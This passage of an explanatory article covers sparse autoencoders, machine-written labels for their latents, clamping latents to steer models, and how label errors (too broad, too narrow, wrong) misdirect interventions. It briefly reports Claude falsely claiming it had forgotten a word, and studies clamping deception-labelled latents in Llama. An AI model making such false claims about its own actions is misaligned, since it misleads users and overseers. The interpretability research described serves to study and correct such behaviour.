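# Errors in automated feature explanations and the interventions they misdirect

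## What latents, labels and clamps are

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to split that activity into parts a person might recognise, called latents. One latent may be active wherever a text mentions the Golden Gate Bridge, another wherever a program contains a bug. An SAE can have millions of latents, too many for people to go through, so a second language model writes a short label for each, and people can search the labels to find the latents they want. Someone who wants a chatbot to flatter its users less can look up latents with labels about flattery and hold them at zero while the chatbot runs. If a label misdescribes its latent, this changes something other than flattery.

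### Activations and latents

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer, it has an activation vector x for each token, which is a list of numbers holding the results of its computation so far on the text up to that point. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a release of SAEs by Alibaba's Qwen Team, covers models in which x has between 2,048 and 5,120 entries.

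Single units of such a network are hard to interpret. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) inspected 50 random neurons of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model, and found that a neuron was typically active in several unrelated contexts. Researchers usually explain this by superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents concepts as directions in the space of x rather than as single entries. A space of several thousand dimensions has room for far more directions than dimensions if the directions only need to be almost perpendicular to one another. The model can therefore represent more concepts than it has dimensions, with some interference between them.

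An SAE is an attempt to recover these directions. It has two halves, an encoder and a decoder, which Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, write as

z(x) = σ(x W_enc + b_enc)

x̂(z) = z W_dec + b_dec

The encoder turns x into a much longer list, z, with one entry per latent. The entry z_f is the activation of latent f, and the latent fires on a token when z_f is above zero. The function σ sets most entries to exactly zero. In *Gemma Scope* (2024), a set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, each latent has its own learned threshold, and σ sets anything below it to zero. In *Qwen-Scope*, σ keeps only the 50 or 100 largest values. Each latent also has a decoder direction d_f, which is one row of the matrix W_dec. The decoder reconstructs x as x̂, the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its latent's activation, plus a constant. Training adjusts the weights so that x̂ comes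 close to x while few latents fire at once.

If superposition is right, there have to be many more latents than dimensions, because every concept needs a direction of its own. The Qwen SAEs have 16 to 64 latents per dimension. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, and in all three fewer than 300 fired on an average token. (About 65% of the latents in the largest did not fire at all over a sample of 10 million tokens.)

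The training objective rewards accurate reconstruction from few parts and doesn't refer to concepts, so the SAE learns whichever directions help with reconstruction. A trained latent has a number, a decoder direction and a record of where it fires, and people have to find out afterwards what, if anything, it stands for. Jørgensen and Hansen therefore treat an SAE as a collection of detectors without known labels. Many papers blur this point a little by using "feature" for both the unit of the SAE and the concept in the language model, whereas *Gemma Scope* reserves "latent" for the unit, since the two may not match.

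Templeton and colleagues describe a case that shows how much work it takes to identify even one latent. A latent in their smallest SAE fired on a misspelt variable, "rihgt", in a Python function. To check whether it was specific to Python, they tried the same bug in C and Scheme, and it fired there too. It did not fire on the same misspelling in directions written in ordinary English, which suggested that it was not a latent for typing errors in general. It also fired on a division by zero and on invalid input to a function, where nothing is misspelt. They interpreted it as a latent for errors in code, broadly understood, but added that they had not shown that it covers all such errors.

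### Labels and where people find them

Nobody can repeat that exercise 34 million times, so an automated pipeline does a cheaper version. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes an open-source pipeline that first runs 10 million tokens of text through the model and the SAE and records where each latent fires. Next, an explainer model (Llama 3.1 70B Instruct) receives 40 passages of 32 tokens each on which the latent fires, with the relevant tokens marked, and writes a short label for what the passages have in common. A scorer model then uses the label to pick out which of a set of other passages the latent fires on, and the label's score is how well the scorer does. For a latent that fires in phrases such as "were forced to retreat" and "want to quickly circle back", the explainer model produced a label about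 prepositions and verbs of directional movement, often a return or a reversal. Paulo and colleagues put the cost of labelling at $200 per million latents. At that price, the explainer model sees only a tiny sample of each latent's activity, which is one source of errors.

The labels then go into a public database. The best known is Neuronpedia, an open-source platform created by Johnny Lin, which covers models from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.3 70B and lets users search more than 50 million latents and other vectors. Users can type a word or phrase, and the site ranks latents by how close their labels are to it in meaning. They can also supply a text, which the site runs through a model to find the latents that fire on it most strongly. Each latent has its own page. On one such page, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the label, the sample passages come from a corpus of 24,576 excerpts, and a list shows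 the tokens that the decoder direction promotes, such as "explanation", "explaining" and "understanding". Users can easily move from the database to a steering tool on the same site.

The quality of the labels has varied with the explainer model. *Announcing Neuronpedia platform for accelerating research*, the post that introduced the platform to researchers, described its labels, written by GPT-3.5-Turbo, as "not currently amazing". Newer labels come from stronger models, such as Gemini Flash 2.5, which Neuronpedia mentions as the source of labels for a Gemma SAE. Google's PAIR research group has published a map for lay readers of 16,384 Gemma Scope latents, which can be searched by label.

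Labels matter even to people who do not use them to search for latents. Templeton and colleagues mostly looked for latents by giving the model a suitable prompt and seeing which ones fired. The five that fired most strongly on the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge" were for the bridge itself, the word "bridge" in several languages, phrases containing "Golden Gate", "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and landmarks such as Machu Picchu. Labels let a person choose among these at a glance, instead of seeing only five numbers between one and 34 million. Templeton and colleagues compare the label to a helpful "variable name" in a program. The comparison also applies to misleading labels, since a misleading variable name does not change how a program runs.

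### The clamp

Steering means changing a model's output by altering its internal activity. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, add the condition that the text should stay coherent and of good quality. To clamp a latent is to steer by fixing its activation at a chosen value, α, while the model runs: zero to suppress it, a high value to amplify it. In the form that goes back to Templeton and colleagues, the procedure at a given layer is this:

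1. Take the activation vector x, encode it to get z(x), and decode that to get the reconstruction x̂(z(x)).
2. Compute the reconstruction error, e = x − x̂(z(x)), and keep it.
3. Replace entry f of z(x) with α and leave every other entry alone. Call the result z_int.
4. Decode the altered list and add the error back: x_int = x̂(z_int) + e.
5. Pass x_int to the rest of the model in place of x, and do the same at every token.

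The error e has to be added back because the reconstruction is imperfect. In the SAEs of Templeton and colleagues, the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations, so up to 35% could be missing. Without e, the model would run on a degraded copy of x even if nobody had changed a latent. Some researchers accept this degradation, and *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) treats adding e back as optional.

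Since the decoder only multiplies and adds, nearly everything in steps 1 to 4 cancels out, and what remains is

x_int = x + (α − z_f(x)) d_f

A clamp adds a multiple of the latent's decoder direction, d_f, to the activation vector. The multiple is the chosen value minus the latent's existing value. If the latent is at 3, clamping it to zero subtracts 3 d_f, and clamping it to 30 adds 27 d_f. Clamping to zero has no effect where the latent is already inactive. The label affects the result only through the earlier choice of f.

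A common variant skips the encoder and adds a fixed multiple of the direction, x_int = x + α d_f, with a negative α to suppress. The added vector is the same whether or not the latent was active. *Qwen-Scope* uses this form, and *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for steering methods, tests it alongside the clamp. Arad and colleagues use an intermediate method. They raise the latent's activation by a multiple of the highest activation that any latent reaches on the prompt, then decode without the error term.

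Researchers choose the strength of a clamp by trial and error. Templeton and colleagues measure α against the latent's highest activation on the SAE's training data, and they typically had to exceed that maximum to see anything interesting. They suspect this is because related latents normally fire together, while a clamp changes only one. With the Golden Gate Bridge latent at ten times its maximum, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. At around a hundred times the maximum, models tend to repeat one token endlessly. *AxBench* also uses multiples of a maximum activation, taken from Neuronpedia, but Jørgensen and Hansen try absolute values from 100 to 575 and choose the best for each latent, so a strength from one paper does not carry over to another.

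Suppression can work well. *Qwen-Scope* gives an example in which a Qwen3 model answered an English prompt with stretches of Chinese mixed in. It ranked the latents by how strongly they fired on the faulty answer, found one for Chinese text near the top, and suppressed it, after which the model answered in English. Chinese text is an easy target, though, because it is visible on the page and anyone can check whether a latent fires on it.

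### From a search term to a clamp

Someone who wants a model to deceive its users less would naturally search the labels for "deception", pick the latents with the most promising labels and clamp them to zero. DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) did much the same with Llama 3.3 70B in *The Secret Agenda*. They searched a dashboard from the company Goodfire for labels related to deception and turned the matching latents down to the minimum, and in some trials also turned them up. One of these latents was labelled "tactical deception and misdirection methods". The Gemma Scope latents they examined had labels including "deception and betrayal", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts".

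Latents on one subject can represent different things, and a person choosing between them has to go by the wording of their labels. The deception latents that Templeton and colleagues published, labelled mostly by Claude, range from "References to entities that are deceived" to "People misleading others, or institutions misleading the public". Such labels describe texts about deception, and Templeton and colleagues warn that knowing about lies is not the same as lying. The same latent can also have more than one label. Number 29589962 in their largest SAE is "Treacherous turns" in the body of the paper and "People exposing their true goals after a triggering event" in the appendix, and each label would bring it up in a different set of searches. It fires most strongly on passages about company takeovers, advertising on dominant platforms and prosecutors who go back on their word.

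Templeton and colleagues once corrected an untruthful answer with a clamp. They asked Claude to forget a word, which a model of this kind cannot do, and Claude claimed to have complied. They then looked at which latents were active just before the answer and noticed one for internal conflicts and dilemmas. A search for "deception" would be unlikely to have found it. When they turned this latent up, clamping it to twice its maximum, Claude gave the word and explained that it could not forget. They chose this single prompt because it reliably produced an untruth, so the result is weak evidence of how often such a correction succeeds.

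When people rely on a label, it can fail in three ways, which the latent for errors in code illustrates. A label is too broad if it covers texts on which the latent doesn't fire. "Spelling mistakes and other errors" would be too broad, because the latent doesn't fire on misspelt English. A label is too narrow if the latent also fires on texts that the label leaves out. "Misspelt variable names" would be too narrow, because the latent also fires on division by zero. A label is wrong if it describes a different concept, such as "directions to turn right". If somebody chooses a clamp based on any of these labels, the intervention is misdirected, meaning that it acts on a concept other than the intended one or on only part of it.

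## How a label is written and where mistakes enter

In the usual pipeline, the explainer model receives only about a thousand words of text on which the latent fired. If those texts aren't representative of everything the latent fires on, they can introduce an error before the explainer model starts writing the label.

### What the explainer model reads

Paulo and colleagues give the explainer model 40 passages. Double angle brackets enclose the tokens on which the latent fired, and a list after each passage gives their activations. Under the instructions, the model may ignore uninformative passages and should summarise patterns instead of quoting marked tokens. It must also settle on one interpretation ("Do not make lists of possible interpretations").

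These rules keep labels short. But if a latent fires on two unrelated kinds of text, they force the explainer model to either leave one out, which makes the label too narrow, or use a phrase vague enough to cover both, which usually makes it too broad.

A worked example in the prompt may also encourage narrow labels. It shows a latent that fires on "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", with the sample answer "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment". Only three sentences support the part about sentiment, and a latent for idioms of every kind could easily produce three positive ones. The explainer model may learn from this example to limit a label to whatever the passages happen to share.

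The passages are also short, at 32 tokens or about two dozen words each, so Paulo and colleagues expect their pipeline to do badly on latents that respond to longer stretches of text. They accepted this because longer passages would mean showing fewer of them or paying for a stronger explainer model. Flattery and deception often depend on what somebody said much earlier in a conversation, so the pipeline may do worse on latents for them than on most others.

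Neuronpedia's methods use fewer texts. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes two of them. The older method, first used on single neurons, gives the explainer model five texts as lists of tokens, each with its activation, and the model completes a sentence that begins "the main thing this neuron does is find". The other, adapted from Paulo and colleagues, gives the model 20 texts with the active tokens marked. Both methods use only the texts on which the latent fires most strongly.

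### Strong and weak activations

The texts that activate a latent most strongly are a poor sample of its activity. Parkhamchuk and Payne, who checked labels by hand, observed in a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong that a latent's strongest activations often look clean and suggest a coherent pattern, while the weaker ones, which make up more than 98% of the total, look different and much noisier.

Paulo and colleagues compared labels written from the passages that activate a latent most strongly with labels written from passages across the whole range of activation. For one latent in Gemma 2 9B, the label the explainer model wrote from the strongest passages covered only buffers, meaning things that separate or protect, in physical, chemical or digital settings. Passages from the whole range showed that the latent also fires on "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy", the television series, and the second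 label included them. The scorer model predicted whether the latent fires on a passage with 74% accuracy using the first label and 93% using the second, where guessing would give 50%.

Sampling from the whole range of activations can also make a label worse. Another latent fires most strongly on descriptions of food, often leftovers, and the label written from its strongest passages scored 89%. When the sample included weaker activations, the explainer model instead produced a label about tokens near prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity. That label scored 54%, hardly better than guessing.

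Across more than 500 latents, the median score was 72% for labels written from the strongest passages and 74% for labels written from the whole activation range. The difference is small because the two ways of choosing passages fail on different latents. Labels from the strongest passages tend to be too narrow. They are good at ruling out texts on which the latent does not fire, but they miss many on which it fires weakly. Labels from the whole range tend to be too broad. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) took four passages from each tenth of the activation range, and its labels were still less accurate for weaker activations.

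More passages of the same kind help only a little. The median rose from 71% with ten passages to 74% with 40, then slipped to 73% with 60. Nor does a better writer seem to solve the problem, since labels by Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 75% and labels by people 74%. (The figure for people comes from only 100 latents.)

### Missing contrasts

These methods show the explainer model only texts on which the latent fires, so the model has to infer from those texts alone which others don't activate the latent.

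*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of wrong labels. Neuronpedia's method, the paper's baseline, labeled a latent in Qwen3-4B "English negative contractions using 'n't'". The latent responds to "can't", but it did not fire at all when Han and colleagues tried "won't" and "don't". Another label, for a latent in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, described land-based habitats, ecosystems, animals or planets, but the latent fires on the word "terrestrial" and fragments of it. GPT-5 wrote the baseline's labels, so a weak explainer model is an unlikely cause. If every marked word is "can't", then "can't", "negative contractions" and "contractions" all fit the evidence equally well, and a text containing "won't" is needed to distinguish them.

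Showing the explainer model only the strongest passages may leave out part of what the latent does. The label can still be too broad, because without contrasting examples, nothing stops the model from generalising too far.

Adding a few random texts would not help much. Paulo and colleagues point out that most latents fire on less than 0.1% of text, so the random texts on which a latent does not fire are extremely varied and seldom contain the token in question. Such texts cannot show whether the latent fires on that token everywhere or only in certain contexts. Someone has to choose or write the contrasting texts with a particular label in mind.

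### A narrow corpus

The passages also depend on the collection of text that researchers run through the model. Before anyone labelled latents by machine, *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed how misleading this can be for single neurons in the final layer of BERT, an earlier Google language model. Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly were about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. In Wikipedia, they described historical events, and each began with a date. In a collection of novels, they described characters taking a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a briefcase or pocket. Anyone who had tried only one of these collections would have confidently chosen a label that was probably wrong.

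Like neuron 221, other neurons showed more than one pattern. The team looked at the top ten sentences for 25 random neurons in four collections of text, and found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. They also tried random directions in the model's activation space, though there is no reason to expect such directions to mean anything. Both annotators saw a pattern in 82% of the ten-sentence sets for random directions, 80% of those for neurons, and 14% of sets of randomly chosen sentences.

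Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to three causes. First, each collection of text occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, so a simple classifier can identify which collection a sentence came from using its activation vector. Second, sentences on similar subjects lie close together within a region, so the ten that lie furthest in almost any direction are likely to be neighbours that share a subject. Third, people readily see patterns. One annotator reported 0.56 patterns per direction and another reported 1.6. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing any interpretation on several collections.

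SAE latents do better than this. Paulo and colleagues also labelled the latents of an SAE with random weights, and the median accuracy of those labels was 54%, compared with 74% for a trained SAE. The gap suggests that labels capture more than the subjects that neighbouring texts share. They also found that labels based on the Pile, a public collection of documents, were about as accurate as labels based on another collection of web text (76% and 74%). They compared only average quality, though, so the result doesn't show whether a label based on one collection would hold on the other. Neuronpedia uses the Pile for its Gemma 2 2B latents, so anyone who clamps one in a chatbot assumes that a pattern found in documents also holds in conversations.

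The corpus also affects which latents have enough passages to be labeled. In the sample of 10 million tokens that Paulo and colleagues used, 15% of the latents in a large Gemma SAE never fired and 30% fired no more than 200 times. With the Pile, the figures were 1% and 15%.

### Letters and line breaks

Some patterns are hard for an explainer model to detect even when the passages are well chosen. A language model receives each token as an entry in a fixed vocabulary, not as a string of letters, and must learn its spelling separately. Parkhamchuk and Payne checked one latent that fires on tokens ending in "u". The explainer model labelled it as detecting "short substrings", which roughly describes a list of such tokens if the last letter is hard to identify. For another latent, the label listed tokens at length but omitted the paragraph breaks that were part of the pattern.

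### Fifty labels checked by hand

Parkhamchuk and Payne evaluated automatic labels for the first 50 latents of a Gemma Scope SAE at layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the labels, using the software that Paulo and colleagues released. Parkhamchuk and Payne also obtained a human-written label for each latent, then judged the automatic label against five criteria. The automatic label should account for most of the latent's activations, take no more than two short sentences, allow for edge cases and weak activations, have clear boundaries, and mention any clear effect on the model's output. Nineteen of the 50 labels (38%) failed at least one criterion.

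| Failure | Labels | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 | Latent 20: a long list of tokens that leaves out paragraph breaks |
| Describes inputs, though the latent is about outputs | 7 | Latent 11: describes the texts on which it fires, though it anticipates a next word to do with applications |
| False | 2 | Latent 6: the preposition "on", though it fires on nouns to do with television |
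| Unclear or too long | 3 | Latent 44: 89 words on weekdays and time ranges, for dates and times in formal announcements of events |

The audit is useful because it sorts the errors by kind, but its headline figure should be treated with some caution. It comes from a forum post about one layer of one small model, and the authors set the criteria and judged the labels themselves. They took the first 50 latents instead of a random sample, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about ±13 percentage points.

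The figure also depends on what counts as a failure. Parkhamchuk and Payne call the three unclear labels technically correct, and a label in the second row may describe a latent's inputs adequately but omit its effect on the output. If a label fails only when it misdescribes the texts on which the latent fires, the audit clearly supports nine failures out of 50, or 18%. The second row is still important to anyone who wants to clamp a latent, because a clamp is meant to change outputs.

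Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) got worse results in *SAEVerbalizer*, where they checked whether Neuronpedia's labels were good enough to train on. They inspected 200 random latents from a much larger SAE, at layer 31 of Gemma 3 27B. For 155 of these, the passages that activated the latent most strongly had no coherent pattern that a label could describe. They judged 22 of the remaining 45 labels inaccurate. The two checks differ in model, SAE, labelling method and criteria, so they can't be combined into one error rate, but neither supports trusting a label without checking it.

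### Agents that test their labels

The most direct way to address missing contrasts is to let the explainer model run experiments. In *SAGE*, GPT-5 starts from the ten strongest passages and writes four candidate labels instead of one. For each candidate, it writes a text that should make the latent fire, and the system runs the text through the model that contains the latent and measures the activation. GPT-5 then accepts, rejects or refines the label, or tries another text. Finally, it combines the accepted labels into one, which can cover two unrelated patterns if the latent has both. For one latent, Neuronpedia's method gave a label about locks that keep parts of a program from interfering with one another. *SAGE* confirmed this in Python, C++ and Java. It also tested "He turned the lock on the door", and the latent did not fire, so the final label explicitly excludes ordinary uses of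 the word.

Han and colleagues compared the two methods on three models, using ten latents from each of four layers per model. They measured how reliably new texts written from a label make the latent fire, and *SAGE* did better in all 12 combinations of model and layer. It scored 0.67 against the other method's 0.12 at layer 23 of GPT-OSS-20B, and 0.97 against 0.75 at layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. This measure favours *SAGE* somewhat, because *SAGE* refines its labels by writing texts and checking whether the latent fires. Its labels had a smaller advantage in predicting activations on existing text, and no advantage at layer 11 of Qwen3-4B. *Automated interpretability and feature discovery in language models with agents* (2026) describes a similar loop, in which an agent tests competing labels on targeted prompts, and also reports better results than with labels written in one go.

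Parkhamchuk and Payne designed their own agent around the failures in their audit. It can:

- fetch passages from any part of the activation range, along with similar texts on which the latent is silent;
- write texts that should make the latent fire, texts that should not, pairs that differ in a single element, and texts meant to break the current label;
- look up the tokens that the latent promotes, and steer the model to observe the effect;
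- score a draft label and revise it;
- save observations and retrieve them before writing the final label.

They found the second of these the most useful. In one run, a latent seemed to respond to the word "video". The agent tested it on sentences about music videos and established that the latent was about recorded evidence. It also found the television pattern in latent 6.

The agent had weaknesses too. It often left findings from early in a long run out of the final label, which is why Parkhamchuk and Payne added the tool for saving them. In several runs, it reached a correct label and then replaced it with a worse one. On one latent, it tested four theories and then made 45 attempts to rephrase the label, which raised the score by 2%. It rarely used steering, the tool meant to catch the seven failures about outputs, because what steering revealed did not raise the score. On 27 latents,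 its labels scored slightly below those of the standard pipeline, but this is as much evidence about the scores as about the labels.

The agent is also expensive, costing $0.39 to $1.70 per latent, roughly 2,000 to 8,500 times as much as the standard pipeline. At that price, relabelling Neuronpedia's 50 million latents and other vectors would cost at least $19 million. It makes more sense to use an agent on the few latents that somebody is about to clamp.

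### Labels in a pattern language

It is easy to write a vague label in ordinary English, so Boggust and colleagues have the explainer model use a small formal language based on regular expressions, the search patterns programmers use. A "symbol" stands for an exact string, a "lexeme" for a word in all its forms, and a "field" for a category of words. The model can put these in sequence, offer alternatives, make a part optional or restrict a pattern to a context. For a latent that fires on times of day followed by "p.m.", the label is `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]`.

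A feature's label has to make clear how general it is. "Color" as a symbol covers only that string, as a lexeme it also covers "colors" and "coloring", and as a field it covers "red" and "blue". "Can't" and negative contractions in general differ in the same way.

The pattern labels were about as accurate as English ones on latents from GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. They were also shorter, with a median of 41 characters against 139 for the English method that marks active tokens in running text. When Boggust and colleagues labelled the same latent several times from different samples of its passages, the pattern language gave identical labels 33.6% of the time and the English method never did. This consistency would help someone searching for every latent on a subject, because latents that do the same thing are more likely to have the same label.

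They also asked 24 AI experts to read a label, then write three phrases that should make the latent fire and one near miss that should not. People did at least as well with the pattern labels as with the English ones on nine of 12 latents, measured by the difference in activation between the phrases and the near miss. An English label about "hours in the 'p.m.' format" led one participant to write about evening times without "p.m.", but nobody made that mistake with the pattern. But the pattern for a latent about days of the week was so terse that many people wrote a single word, such as "Monday", which barely made the latent fire. The label `[:field musician:]`, for a latent that fires on the names of famous musicians, wrongly suggests that the latent would fire on "guitarist".

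The explainer model still gets only the ten strongest passages and no contrasting passages, so a pattern label can be precise but wrong. The user study used only latents that already had accurate labels of both kinds, so it shows that people understand good pattern labels but doesn't show that the method produces more of them.

### Labels from the decoder direction

*SAEVerbalizer* dispenses with passages when it labels a latent. Meng and colleagues take the latent's decoder direction, the same vector that a clamp adds or subtracts, and put it into a language model while the model reads a fixed prompt that ends "The target concept is:". At one layer, they change the activation vector h at each of the last four tokens of the prompt to

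h′ = h + α n d̂

where d̂ is the decoder direction scaled to length one, n is the average length of the activation vectors at those tokens, and α is 0.2. The model then completes the sentence. An untrained model can hardly do this: its answers agreed with Neuronpedia's labels for at most 2.5% of latents. Meng and colleagues therefore trained the layers above the injection point on up to 48,000 pairs of directions and labels, which another language model had selected from Neuronpedia as the more reliable ones.

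The best version, built on Gemma 3 27B, agreed with Neuronpedia's label between 52% and 81% of the time for latents outside the training set, depending on how Meng and colleagues chose the test latents. Versions built on smaller models did much worse. The trained model also worked on a second SAE for the same layer without further training, which could make it unnecessary to collect passages for every new SAE.

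Labels written from a latent's direction were sometimes better than Neuronpedia's. One latent fires most strongly on the word "forever" in varied contexts. Neuronpedia's label for it was "lasting, enduring, eternal states", and the one from the direction was "forever".

Agreement with Neuronpedia is a weak test of accuracy, as Meng and colleagues acknowledge, because Neuronpedia's labels are based on the passages that activate a feature most strongly and may themselves be wrong. The test is also lenient, because the language model that judged agreement was told to answer yes if one label was a subset or superset of the other. For example, "negative contractions" would count as agreeing with "can't". A label that is too broad or too narrow can therefore pass, and a model trained on such labels may learn to write more of them.

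## Precision and recall of a label

A label can be too broad or too narrow, and a single score can easily obscure which of these opposite errors has occurred. Precision and recall are two ratios that distinguish them. Both are calculated by treating the label as a prediction of when the latent fires.

### The two ratios

Take a corpus of texts. Let L be the set of texts that fit the label, and A the set of texts on which the latent fires. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, interpret a label as the claim that the unit it describes fires on everything in L and on nothing else. To measure how far the claim holds, count the texts in L, the texts in A and the texts in both, written L ∩ A:

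label precision = |L ∩ A| / |L|

label recall = |L ∩ A| / |A|

Label precision is how often the latent fires on texts that fit the label, and it drops when the label is too broad. Label recall is how often the label fits texts on which the latent fires, and it drops when the label is too narrow.

Deciding whether a text belongs to L takes some judgement, because English is vague. Huang and colleagues point out that readers disagree about whether "years between 2000 and 2003" includes 2000 and 2003. Deciding whether a text belongs to A requires a rule, because a latent fires on individual tokens and a text has many. Usually, a text belongs to A if the latent's activation is above zero on at least one token.

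To illustrate precision and recall, suppose a corpus has 100,000 texts. Of these, 1,000 contain flattery, and 50 of those 1,000 flatter someone's poems.

- Too broad: the label is "flattery", but the latent fires only on flattery of poems.
- Too narrow: the label is "flattery of somebody's poems", but the latent fires on flattery of every kind.
- Wrong: the label is "flattery", but the latent fires on 1,000 texts about gardening, ten of which happen to contain some flattery.

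| Label | Texts that fit it | Texts on which the latent fires | Texts in both | Label precision | Label recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too broad | 1,000 | 50 | 50 | 5% | 100% |
| Too narrow | 50 | 1,000 | 50 | 100% | 5% |
| Wrong | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 1% | 1% |

The overlap of ten in the last row is what chance would produce. One text in a hundred contains flattery, so about ten in any thousand chosen without regard to flattery will. Nearly all texts neither fit the label nor make the latent fire, so even the wrong label matches its latent on 98% of the corpus, and accuracy would not be a useful measure here.

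Neither precision nor recall is enough on its own to judge a label. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) illustrate this in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* with a neuron that responds to pets and is shown six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The correct label, "pet", scores 1 on both measures, but "animal" also has a recall of 1, and "dog" also has a precision of 1. They then ran a more general check on neurons from vision and language models. They took a good label, either removed half of its matches at random or doubled them by adding random ones, and checked whether the score fell. Adding matches never lowered recall, and removing them lowered precision for only 46% of neurons.

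Researchers therefore often combine the two in the F1 score, which is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 |L ∩ A| / (|L| + |A|)

F1 passed both checks, falling for 94% of neurons in one and nearly all of them in the other. However, it does not show whether a label is too broad or too narrow. The broad label and the narrow label in the example both have an F1 of 0.095, but clamping the latent with the broad label to zero will remove too little flattery, while clamping the one with the narrow label will remove too much.

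### Papers that swap the two words

Many papers reverse the comparison and treat the latent as a detector of a concept, so the concept's presence is the ground truth and the latent's firing is the prediction. The two ratios are calculated the same way, but the one called precision is now called recall, and vice versa.

| Ratio | If the label predicts the latent | If the latent detects the concept |
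|---|---|---|
| Of the texts that fit the label, the share on which the latent fires | Precision of the label | Recall, or sensitivity, of the latent |
| Of the texts on which the latent fires, the share that fit the label | Recall of the label | Precision, or specificity, of the latent |

Oikarinen and colleagues call the first convention "simulation" and the second "classification", and regard the choice as arbitrary. They add that the literature uses both, with conflicting definitions of precision as a result. Huang and colleagues follow the first. Jørgensen and Hansen follow the second, and describe high precision as "almost exclusive activation" and high recall as activation on most occurrences of the concept. When a paper reports 100% precision and 5% recall, the label may therefore be too narrow or too broad, depending on the convention. ("Specificity" is a further trap, because in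 medical statistics it means the share of healthy people whom a test correctly clears.)

The detector convention suits Jørgensen and Hansen because they start from concepts. They use posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, whose users have tagged each post with its subjects, and look for latents that match a tag. A difficulty is that tags differ in frequency. Suppose that a latent fires on every post with a certain tag and also, by mistake, on one in a thousand of the rest. If the tag is common, the mistakes hardly matter, but if it is rare, they can outnumber the correct firings. The ordinary F1 score would favour latents for common tags, so Jørgensen and Hansen adjust it:

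calibrated F1 = 2TP / (2TP + w FP + FN), where w = (1 − π₀) π / (π₀ (1 − π))

TP is the number of tagged posts on which the latent fires, FP is the number of untagged posts on which it fires, and FN is the number of tagged posts on which it does not fire. The tag's frequency is π, and π₀ is a reference frequency, set to 0.1%. The weight w adjusts the score to what it would be if every tag had frequency π₀. For a tag on 1% of posts, each firing on an untagged post counts about ten times.

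The same reasoning applies to any comparison between published figures. Label precision depends only on texts that fit the label, so it stays the same if a corpus contains more or fewer of them, provided they are of the same kinds. Label recall changes, because it also depends on how many other texts make the latent fire. If researchers instead choose test texts by whether the latent fires, as in most automatic scoring, the recall they measure also holds for the corpus, but the precision doesn't.

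A label can also have low precision because the latent fires erratically rather than because the label is wrong. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) separate the two causes by testing latents without using labels. They show a language model 15 passages on which a latent fires, have it write ten similar ones, and measure the share that make the latent fire. This share is the latent's sensitivity in a stricter sense than the one in the table, since it compares texts with other texts instead of with a label. Of 1,347 latents with high interpretability scores in a large Gemma Scope SAE, 82 had a sensitivity of one half or less.

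### Test sentences for 300 neurons

The best-known direct measurement, by Huang and colleagues, dates from before SAE labels were common. It tested labels from a 2023 project in which Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 label 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. GPT-4 then used each label to guess the neuron's activations on a few passages, and the label's score was the correlation between the guesses and the actual activations. About 1,700 labels, or 0.6%, scored at least 0.8. Huang and colleagues drew 300 at random from this high-scoring group.

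Huang and colleagues built two sets of sentences for each neuron. For the first, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the label and put each into a sentence. If the neuron did not fire on the phrase, the label was too broad. For the second, the researchers searched a large corpus for phrases on which the neuron fired, and GPT-3.5 judged whether each phrase fit the label. If a phrase did not fit, the label was too narrow. The researchers checked the sentences by hand and found more than 95% of them valid. Most mistakes involved labels about spelling, which language models judge badly, so the researchers used a program for those labels. They also removed ambiguous cases.

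On average, the labels had a precision of 0.64, a recall of 0.50 and an F1 of 0.56. A neuron with the label "years, specifically four-digit years" fired on 1959, stayed silent on 2003, and fired in a sentence about revamping a website. Another, labelled "days of the week", fired in a sentence about Wednesday but missed Thursday. The labels were far from worthless, since random pairs of neurons and labels had an F1 of zero. But F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with GPT-4's score, so within this top group, a higher score was no sign of a better label. One reason is that the score used only ten passages, which seldom included a near miss. (A separate test found hardly any evidence that the neurons influenced the model's output in the way their labels implied.)

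These numbers depend on the test sentences. When a language model lists 20 examples of a category, it probably begins with typical ones, so the precision of 0.64 could be higher or lower on real text, which is more varied. Neurons also tend to respond to more unrelated things than SAE latents do, which lowers recall for any short label. The result is a good reason to distrust high scores, but the figures do not apply to SAEs.

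### Word patterns as labels

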